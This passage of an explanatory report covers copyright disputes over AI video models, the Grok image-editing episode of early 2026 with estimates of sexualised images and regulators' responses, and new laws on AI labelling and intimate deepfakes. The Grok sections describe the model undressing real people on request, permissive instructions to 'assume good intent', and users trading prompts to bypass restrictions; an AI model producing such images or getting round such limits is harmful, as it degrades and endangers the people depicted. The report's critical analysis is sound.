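The studios had leverage over ByteDance because it wanted customers outside China, although The Decoder doubted that they could easily enforce copyright against a Chinese company. ByteDance's app CapCut reports more than 400 million monthly users worldwide, and ByteDance needed foreign courts, app stores and business partners to tolerate its new model. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had also sued another Chinese developer, MiniMax, in 2025, so ByteDance could not assume that the studios were bluffing. The studios did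 not have to carry out their threat in the months that followed, and Atlas Cloud counted no studio lawsuit over Seedance 2.0 by 16 July.

The Japanese government responded quickly. Onoda spoke up one day after the launch, and Japan had asked ByteDance for changes within two weeks. But ByteDance had announced its first limits before that request became public, and the government was acting partly for Japanese publishers and animators. In the United States, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch did not demand an immediate shutdown until 16 March, the day Caixin confirmed the pause. They repeated a video creator's claim that Seedance had copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*). The two senators could embarrass ByteDance but had no power to order it to withdraw the model,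 and it opened Seedance to Americans three weeks after their demand.

The developers could also meet the studios' demands quickly, because both ran their models on their own servers and could add a filter for a character such as SpongeBob without retraining. If the models had been open-weight, the developers could not have responded to a letter by adding that filter to copies that users ran themselves.

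### Fair use and users' freedom

OpenAI has long argued that training a model on publicly available material is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California largely accepted this defence for language models that Anthropic and Meta had trained on books, although the judge in the Anthropic case let a claim over the company's pirated copies go ahead.

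Those rulings give video developers only limited help. Neither decision depended on a model reproducing the authors' books for its users, whereas Seedance produced Darth Vader on request. A developer could successfully defend training on copyrighted works and still be found to infringe copyright through the clips its model generates. ByteDance did not publicly defend the copies its users made, and responded to the studios by promising better safeguards.

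OpenAI put more emphasis on its users' freedom. When it announced its first changes, it complained that "overmoderation is super frustrating", but accepted that it should be conservative while the world adjusted to the technology. Altman wrote that some rights holders were excited about a new kind of "interactive fan fiction", as long as they could decide how people used their characters. Fans have long drawn and rewritten the characters they love, and rights holders have usually not sued them.

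This argument has some force, because an opt-in rule also blocks lawful uses. A court might well find that a parody of a famous character is fair use, but a filter that detects only the character blocks the parody before the satirist can make that defence.

It is a weaker defence of how OpenAI launched the app, because the company could have begun with characters whose owners had agreed and added others as it signed licences. *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook* argues that letting users copy famous characters has become a reliable way to create excitement about a new model. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* also describes the two launches as similar. Sora's early popularity fits that theory, though people had other reasons to try a new video generator. Altman said the videos had felt more different from AI images than people expected, which may explain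 why OpenAI misjudged the reaction. But the company had written an opt-out rule for characters before launch, so it must have expected users to generate them.

### People without a studio or an estate

J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, said of OpenAI's agreements with King's family and Cranston: "That's all well and good if you're famous." He argued that the company responded to the outrage of a very small group, while women were harassed with fetish videos that got past its ban on nudity. Days earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported that many Sora videos showed women being strangled.

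Some people were even famous enough to profit from fakes of themselves. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let everyone use his cameo, and videos of him drew more than a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg. Paul, who announced that he was an investor in OpenAI, could treat an absurd fake as publicity, but a teacher can't do the same with a fake made by pupils.

A complaint about one person's likeness can also protect other people, depending on what the developer changes. OpenAI's promise to King's family protected King, while ByteDance's ban on uploading real faces, which followed the outcry over Cruise and Pitt, also protected people who aren't famous. OpenAI started with a similar ban but had relaxed it by March 2026. CapCut's list of safeguards for Seedance 2.5 includes a policy against unauthorised likenesses but no longer mentions a block on real faces.

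Small copyright owners are not much better off. An illustrator who sells prints online owns her characters as fully as Disney owns its, but a filter can block only the characters that someone has set it up to recognise. CapCut promises "direct collaboration with rightsholders" and a button for reporting videos. The MPA's members can rely on the collaboration, but the illustrator will probably have to find the copies herself and report them one at a time.

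## How did regulators respond to Grok's sexualised images?

OpenAI and ByteDance added filters for film studios within days, but the women and children whom Grok users undressed in images had to rely mostly on governments. xAI restricted the feature twice within 16 days of its launch, while regulators in several countries demanded answers. The formal cases have moved far more slowly. As of early December 2026, neither Ofcom, which regulates online services in the UK, nor the European Commission is known to have reached a final decision, and no fine over the images has been made public.

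### An image editor inside a public feed

People can use Grok through its own app and website or inside X, Elon Musk's social network. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature that could alter photographs of real people, according to The Independent. A user could type a request under any photo on X and get back a realistic altered version, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. SpaceDaily gives "remove her clothes" as an example of such a request.

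People had made intimate deepfakes for years, but they usually had to find a tool, upload a photograph and send the result to someone. On X, they could reply to a photograph with a short request, and the Grok account would post the altered version publicly. The victim's followers could see it, and strangers could copy the wording and use it on someone else. The New York Times (2026) found that within days the images outnumbered the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

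xAI had also chosen looser rules than its competitors. OpenAI blocked uploads showing any photorealistic person when it launched Sora 2 three months earlier. xAI offered a "spicy mode" that generated explicit content and used it as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Virginia later sued over the images. Its lawsuit quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean a person is underage, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported.

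*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, which left few people to notice a problem. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### How many images Grok made

Three groups estimated the scale of the abuse from what Grok had posted on X.

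| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |
| The New York Times | Roughly 4.4 million posts | Nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | 29 December to 9 January | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised adults or children; about 23,000 appeared to show children |

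The most widely quoted estimate, 3 million sexualised images, came from the CCDH, a British nonprofit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, with help from AI software, and applied that share to everything Grok had generated in the period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average at 190 a minute.

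With a sample that large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The total includes any picture the CCDH judged to be sexualised, so it isn't a count of real people undressed without their consent. Some images may show invented people, and dozens may show the same victim.

The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on far fewer images. The figure of 23,000 comes from roughly 100 sampled images, each representing about 230 on X. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. Mistakes about age could matter more. If the software had wrongly classed one in 200 of the sexualised adults as children, and nobody had corrected it, about 65 of the 100 images would actually show adults. Mistaking teenagers for adults would make the estimate too low.

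Vergnolle describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. This overstates the evidence, because the CCDH estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children, and some of those may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation also said that Grok had produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026), so the CCDH's extrapolation is not the only evidence that such images exist.

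The New York Times reached a lower total partly because it counted only images of women, covered a slightly shorter period and used a conservative method. AI Forensics did not try to estimate a total. Computer Weekly reports that 81% of the images AI Forensics found of people in minimal attire showed people presenting as women. The AI Forensics sample began four days before the new feature appeared, so people were probably already using Grok to make such images.

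All three groups could study the images because Grok had posted them publicly. None of the estimates includes images made in Grok's own app, which the groups couldn't see.

### What xAI restricted, and what still worked

xAI made its first change on 9 January, when it limited the feature on X to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images, since most casual users would not pay to make one. But it didn't stop a subscriber from undressing anyone. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

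On 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all users, including subscribers, according to Muvija M's *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. In places where pictures of people in bikinis or underwear were illegal, it also blocked requests for them, according to Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* and IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

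A restriction based on the user's location protects people poorly, because the victim may live somewhere else. A man in a country without a relevant law could generate a sexualised picture of a woman in London and send it to her colleagues without disguising his location.

The restrictions on X also did not cover Grok's other versions. More than a week after the second change, Engadget reported that the standalone app was still undressing real people in images. Virginia alleges that both the app and the website did this, and that users openly traded prompts for getting around the existing limits. In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that xAI still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Reuters' own tests found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said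 those people had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

These findings show that people could still make the images, but not how often they did. A group of state attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January that its limited measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). Both can be true, because removing a button from a busy public feed deters most people, while a determined user can open another app. To learn how much the abuse fell, researchers would have to repeat the CCDH's count on X and find a way to sample the private apps.

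### The company's defence

X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk also accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

The company defended itself more fully in November, after it had become part of Musk's SpaceX and changed its name from xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said explicit images of real people made without consent had no place in Grok either. It said "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It also said it takes action against users' accounts and reports users to the police.

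Users who asked for illegal images bear responsibility, but so does xAI. Although a company cannot foresee every trick, any developer testing an editor for photographs of people should expect the request "remove her clothes". Grok also both made the images and published them. xAI responded in eleven days, which is quick for a large company, but that speed also suggests that it could have restricted the feature before launch.

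Virginia claims that weak safeguards were deliberate, "not a failure but a feature". It says most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images. No court has yet tested these claims. Vergnolle likewise argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The published instructions and the marketing support the claim that xAI wanted a permissive product, but they are weaker evidence that it wanted Grok to produce sexualised images.

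### How the authorities' powers compare

The table counts days from 29 December, when the editing feature appeared on X.

| Authority | Legal power | First formal step | Days | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National blocks on Grok | Temporary bans in January | 24 at most | No fine publicly known |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation, 12 January | 14 | Open, with no provisional finding as of October |
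| California's attorney general | State laws on deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Investigation, 14 January | 16 | No fine or settlement publicly known |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | 28 | Undecided |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection laws | Lawsuits, 23 November | 329 | Newly filed |

A national block is the least targeted of these powers because it cuts off every use of Grok, including harmless ones. It also does nothing about images already circulating. But a country can impose one without a finding about how the company ran its service, and the company loses users immediately. SpaceDaily reported on 22 January that several countries had banned Grok, and Rankin names Malaysia and Indonesia among them.

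Ofcom moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and setting a deadline of 9 January for a response (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and xAI announced a second set of restrictions on 14 January. California opened an investigation the same day (The Markup, *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints*, 2026).

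So many authorities acted in the same fortnight that nobody outside xAI can tell which one prompted its changes. But xAI made both changes before any regulator had ruled against it, so the prospect of losing access to whole countries, along with the bad publicity, evidently mattered more than any actual penalty.

Ofcom can make a similar threat, but it needs a court order to carry it out. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or internet providers block it. The court can act before the investigation ends, but only in the most serious cases of continuing failure and where an order is proportionate. X's January restrictions therefore weakened the case for a block, since Ofcom would have to show continuing failure. X could still be fined for what had already happened,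 up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Eleven months of investigation in the UK

Ofcom has to collect evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can impose a fine. In February and March its staff tested X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision.

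On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation. The Online Safety Act applies to X because it covers services on which users share content with each other, but it does not cover the way the standalone Grok service generates images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Putting Grok inside a public feed made the abuse much worse, but it also allowed Ofcom to investigate X. Ofcom would have had much less power to act if xAI had offered the same editor only in its own app.

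On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to focus on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. It stopped examining X's duties to protect children from pornography, after its staff found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X and X immediately fixed the fault. Ofcom made no finding on those duties and may return to them.

The age-check fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, but its discovery is an argument for slow investigations, because a regulator with legal powers to demand information can find problems that no journalist has reported. However, the people in the January images are still waiting for a ruling from the investigation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also investigated.

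### The European case

The European Commission's case is partly about whether X completed the required risk assessments, which could make it easier to prove. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of its service every year and take steps to reduce them. It must also send the Commission a separate assessment before adding a feature that could seriously change those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and that the risks to Europeans "seem to have materialised".

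Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without naming Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", and the reports treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or related closely enough that X must assess its risks, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. If the Commission accepts that it is separate, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by assigning it to another company in the same group.

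The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, including some about antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. On 5 December it fined X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising records and researchers' access to data. That fine came before the image editor and was unrelated to it.

The Commission opened the earlier case in December 2023 and took about two years to reach that decision. At the same speed, it would rule on Grok in early 2028. It might rule sooner on a clear failure to file an assessment, but Vergnolle warns that American officials are pressing the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

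### American states

Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after opening the investigation. He gave the company five days to describe what it was doing to stop the images. He demanded that xAI stop creating sexual deepfakes and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. The second demand addresses the company's argument that users were to blame.

A deepfake pornography law that Bonta cited had taken effect only about two weeks before the letter, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). The law may therefore not cover images from the last days of December. Bonta also relied on older laws against child abuse images and unfair business practices.

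Regulators can write a demand letter quickly, but the company's answer may not satisfy them. On 17 February, 27 days after the deadline, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said stopping would not earn xAI "a pass on what you did". His office was still in talks with the company, which he accused of deflecting responsibility.

Virginia and Oregon took longer to act but went further by asking courts for money. They sued X and SpaceX as well as Grok's developer. Because the lawsuits rely on consumer protection law, much of Virginia's case concerns what the companies told the public about their safeguards. For example, Virginia alleges that X misled people in January about its changes to image editing.

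Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits the companies made from the violations, and an order against further ones. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million, a small sum for them, while a million would cost $2.5 billion. Victims have also sought compensation through a class action filed in California on 23 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

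### What xAI and its rivals released next

xAI restricted Grok's image editor on X after the episode, but there is little evidence that it changed its wider approach. It did not withdraw the image generator, and according to Bonta, it still allowed some sexualised content for subscribers a month after the restrictions.

xAI's rivals had less to change if, as Virginia alleges, most of them already blocked such images. Their later decisions don't follow a clear pattern. ByteDance limited realistic faces after the outcry over film stars, and Google did not connect Omni's lack of a speech editor with Grok. OpenAI had relaxed Sora's rules on photographs of real people by March, two months after Grok users had shown how readily people would alter such photographs without permission.

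## What does the law now require of AI-generated video and images?

Regulators pursued Grok mainly under laws that predated its image editor, but legislators have since added rules for AI-generated media. By early December 2026, the EU, China, India, South Korea and California required companies to mark or label AI-generated content. American law requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and an EU ban on tools that make intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December. The law on the use of a person's likeness is less developed, and the main American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, is still a bill.

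### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the company that supplies an AI system, the "provider", to put a machine-readable mark in everything the system generates and give people a way to detect it. A professional user, or "deployer", who makes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need a tool to read it and must be able to see or hear the label without one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

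Providers must mark a video in which the system has replaced someone's face or synthesised speech in a particular person's voice, but they don't have to mark minor edits, such as removing red-eye or background noise. Google would therefore have to mark clips from Gemini Omni's speech editor if it ever released the feature in Europe.

The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. A clip can count even if the person in it does not exist, as long as such a person plausibly could, and even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. A realistic video of a politician giving a speech counts, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

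The only delay to Article 50 has now ended. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to add marks if their systems were on the market before 2 August. The extension did not cover newer systems or the duty to label deepfakes. The regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

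A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but it doesn't specify a technology. On 10 June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet these requirements (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The published drafts of the code called for providers to combine an invisible watermark with signed data in the file.

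Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicted that the code would become an important reference point even though signing is voluntary. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, then judged the code adequate for showing compliance, which made that outcome more likely. Companies that do not sign have to prove by other means that their marks are good enough. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

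Authorities will focus on whether signatories have kept their promises, and may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code. But signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company is complying with the law.

### Private users and platforms

The AI Act does not require individuals to label deepfakes they make for purely personal reasons, even if they post them on social media. The Commission's draft guidelines were stricter. Conventus Law noted that under the draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies could not claim the personal exemption. heise online's *AI Transparency* described the same limit for private content that could influence political opinion. The final guidelines, dated 20 July, list deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity as exempt, without the limit on political content.

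The change spares ordinary users from having to decide whether a joke is political, but it leaves a large gap. An anonymous amateur does not have to label a deepfake of a minister, even one meant to deceive people, although a paid satirist does. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation, but an authority may find it hard to prove that an anonymous account belongs to a paid campaigner.

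The act also does not require a platform that only hosts other people's clips to mark or label them, though the Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks. Article 50 would therefore not have required the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested to label more posts or to keep the marks they stripped.

### Marking rules outside Europe

| Law | Start date | Who must mark or label | What platforms must do |
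|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | Providers add a hidden mark; professional users add a visible label | Nothing under this act |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible and hidden marks; users declare AI content when they post it | Look for marks and label the post |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Companies that offer AI products | Nothing as mere hosts |
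| India, amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Services that offer AI tools | Large ones ask uploaders, check the answers and label the post |
| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than a million monthly users | From January 2027, large ones show users any origin data in the file |

China's rules deal most directly with the weakness that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. They require platforms to label posts according to how strong the evidence is that AI made them. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if the file carries a hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if the mark is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the file, and as suspected of being AI-generated if the platform finds only technical traces of AI. A user can still ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must explain the user's duties and keep a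 record for at least six months.

India also places duties on platforms, and those that fail to meet them risk losing their legal protection for what users post. The government's draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture. The final rules dropped this fixed size, which would have spoiled many harmless clips, but still require a prominent label.

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts the labeling duty on companies that supply AI products and generally leaves out people who only use them. For example, the Act does not require a film studio to label a scene it makes with another company's generator. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines in the first year.

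California's law was due to start in January 2026, but legislators delayed it to the same day in August as the EU's. Providers must put hidden information in images, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. They risk a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation. From 2027, the law will also prohibit large platforms from knowingly removing origin data where they can avoid it, whereas the EU only encourages platforms to keep it.

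### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or realistic AI-made ones. The ban took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

To make a valid removal request under the Take It Down Act, the victim or a representative must sign it, identify the image, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any copies it knows of, according to the National Law Review. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, video-sharing and gaming services among those the law can cover.

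The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims to use the site once the 48-hour removal deadline had passed.

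The FTC's early enforcement included warning letters to 12 companies that sell nudification tools. It said the companies appeared to lack a process for victims to request removal, and threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It also told them that the letters did "not reflect a formal determination" of a violation.

In its letters, the FTC objected to the missing removal process because the act does not ban the tools. A nudification company could add a complaint form, respond to complaints promptly and keep selling its product. The FTC could still try to stop it under the older ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the agency also mentions in the letters.

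Forty-eight hours is short for a legal process, but a model generating sexualised images at the average rate estimated for Grok in January, 190 a minute, would produce about 547,000 more in that time. Each victim also has to discover the image and file a request with every platform that hosts it. India gives platforms only two hours after a complaint about intimate images or impersonation, and three hours after a government or court order. Such short deadlines limit the spread of an image but leave staff little time to check whether the complaint is true.

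### Bans on tools that make intimate deepfakes

The EU's new ban applies before anyone shares an image. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, supported it because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly addressed how such content spreads on platforms. Since 2 December, a company may not offer an AI system in the EU if either of these is true:

- Its purpose is to make realistic images, video or audio of identifiable people's intimate parts, or of those people in sexual activity, without their explicit consent.
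- It can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The same conditions apply to systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Companies and authorities can still test whether a model produces such material.

The second condition matters most for general image generators, because their developers would all deny intending to make a nudification tool. A provider can satisfy it with filters, refusal training, monitoring and a way to report abuse, but these measures must demonstrably work. A generator does not automatically become illegal if someone bypasses these safeguards once, but the provider faces much greater legal risk if it knows about the bypass and does nothing.

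The ban defines intimate material narrowly, covering exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, for example, but not partial nudity that leaves them covered. It therefore doesn't apply to a realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini, and would miss many of the Grok-generated images that humiliated the people they depicted. Other laws may still apply to those images.

The ban on using these systems also has a gap, because it applies only to deployers, and the AI Act does not count someone acting privately as a deployer. A teenager who uses such a system at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law instead. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images.

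Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is again the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which might not deter it. An order to withdraw the product from the European market would hurt it more.

Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence applies to people acting at home, whom the EU ban does not cover, and it can include images of someone in underwear. The British government also announced plans to use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise the supply of nudification tools, and to give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images.

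### Ownership of a face and voice

Most fakes of real people are not sexual, so the bans on intimate deepfakes do not cover them. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader remedy. Its amendment to copyright law would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their permission, and seek compensation. The protection would last until 50 years after their death. Parody and satire would remain legal. The government first aimed for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026.

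The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Anyone, famous or not, could control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and heirs could keep that control for up to 70 years after the person's death. Platforms would have to remove an unauthorised copy after being notified and use digital fingerprints to stop users from uploading the same file again. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary and parody.

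For now, Americans depend on state laws. Tennessee has explicitly protected voices against AI imitation since July 2024, but many other states offer less protection. A federal right would be most useful to people without a studio or union to represent them, because they could cite a law instead of hoping a company took their complaint seriously. They would still have to find the copy and, if the platform refused to remove it, pay for a lawsuit.

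### A politician's clip posted in Paris

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a user in Paris asks an American company's model for a realistic video of a French minister announcing a tax that does not exist. The user posts the video on a very large platform with a Chinese owner. It is not sexual, and the minister did not agree to it.

| Who | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Put a machine-readable mark in the clip and offer a way to detect it | When the model generates the clip |
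| The user, if posting privately | Nothing under Article 50, but French criminal law requires a disclosure unless the fake is obvious | On publication |
| The user, if working for a campaign | Add a visible or audible label as well | By the time each viewer first sees the clip |
| The platform | Reduce the risks its service creates, possibly by labelling deepfakes; remove the clip if it is illegal | Yearly risk assessments; removal promptly after learning that the clip is illegal |

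The developer's location makes no difference, because it offers the model in Europe. If the clip had been made four days earlier, on 1 December, a model launched before August could still have legally produced it without a mark, because the deadline for such models had not yet passed.

French law largely closes the gap left by the personal exemption. Since 2024, publishing a deepfake of another person online without their consent, and without making its origin clear, has carried a penalty of up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The Commission's guidelines leave such national laws intact, but a user in a member state without one might have no duty to label the clip.

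Nobody has to remove the clip merely because AI made it. The minister can report it under the Digital Services Act and argue that it breaks French law. The platform must then assess the complaint promptly, though the EU sets no deadline in hours. If the user had disclosed that the clip was fake, the minister would have a weaker case.

China's labelling measures apply to services offered in China, so they would not cover the post in Paris even though the platform is Chinese-owned. They would apply if someone copied the post to a Chinese app. America's Take It Down Act would not help the minister either, because the clip shows nothing intimate. If it did, the minister could also ask the platform's American service to remove it, and the service would have 48 hours to comply.

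### When a new model arrives

These duties depend mostly on what a clip shows, so they apply to new models without an amendment. A platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate deepfake, whether it was made with a 2024 image editor or a new generator. The American law covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image, so it applies to more clips as models improve.

Rules that contain fixed numbers age less well. China's technical standard requires a visible label on a video to last at least two seconds. That is a quarter of an 8-second clip from Veo 3 but a fifteenth of a 30-second clip from Seedance 2.5, and a viewer who starts halfway through could miss the label. California's threshold is a million monthly users, so a new company with a better model than its larger rivals' is exempt until it has that many.

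The EU tried to avoid this problem by tying its marking standard to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Providers must update their marks as accepted practice improves, but they don't have to use experimental research or a method that nobody sells yet. This is fair to developers, but the law can require little when a new kind of media appears before a reliable way to mark it. For example, the Commission allows real-time content such as virtual worlds to go unmarked if marking is not feasible, nobody records the content, and users know that AI is producing it.

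Detection has a similar weakness. The Commission wants one public method that can check clips from any company, but lets providers use their own tools until a standard exists. Until then, a viewer with a suspicious clip may have to try several detectors.

Writing a new prohibition takes much longer than launching a feature. The EU adopted its ban on 8 July 2026, 191 days after Grok's image editor appeared on X, and the ban took effect 147 days after its adoption. This was quick for European legislation, but between February and July ByteDance doubled the length of the clips its main video model could make. During such a gap, regulators can enforce general duties that are already in force, as they did with Grok under the Digital Services Act.

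### Free speech and satire

Critics argue that bans on AI tools can restrict lawful speech. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemned nudification apps and the use of Grok to nudify people, but called Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. A ban that covers a general image editor because someone could misuse it would also restrict artists and other lawful users.

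The EU's version answers some of this criticism. It exempts consensual images, cartoons and pictures of people who cannot be identified, and general-purpose providers can comply by taking reasonable precautions. These limits make the law easier to defend, but they also mean it misses many degrading images. A similar law could still fail in an American court because the First Amendment protects speech more strongly than European law does.

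Removal laws carry a different risk, which is that platforms will take down lawful images. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but leaves it open to penalties if it wrongly keeps one up. The act also doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted the image. A cautious company will therefore remove doubtful images, and someone could file a false request to suppress embarrassing footage. The short deadline is justified because the law covers only intimate images, where a delay can do a victim lasting harm. But legislators could keep the deadline and also penalise people who knowingly make false requests.

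Labels restrict speech less than bans or removals, but they can spoil satire that works by looking real at first. The EU lets satirical works carry a less intrusive disclosure, but only if the satire is evident to the audience. A clip that is both informative and creative must carry the ordinary label. When judging whether a clip could deceive, its maker must also consider viewers who know little about AI, including children and older people if they are likely to see it. A deadpan satirist may therefore have to use the ordinary label.

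American courts have been sceptical of laws on political deepfakes. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris brought the first challenge. The EU's more moderate approach leaves such a parody online with a disclosure. But a less intrusive label may protect the politician very little, because warnings worked poorly in the experiments with fake confessions.

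### Open-weight models

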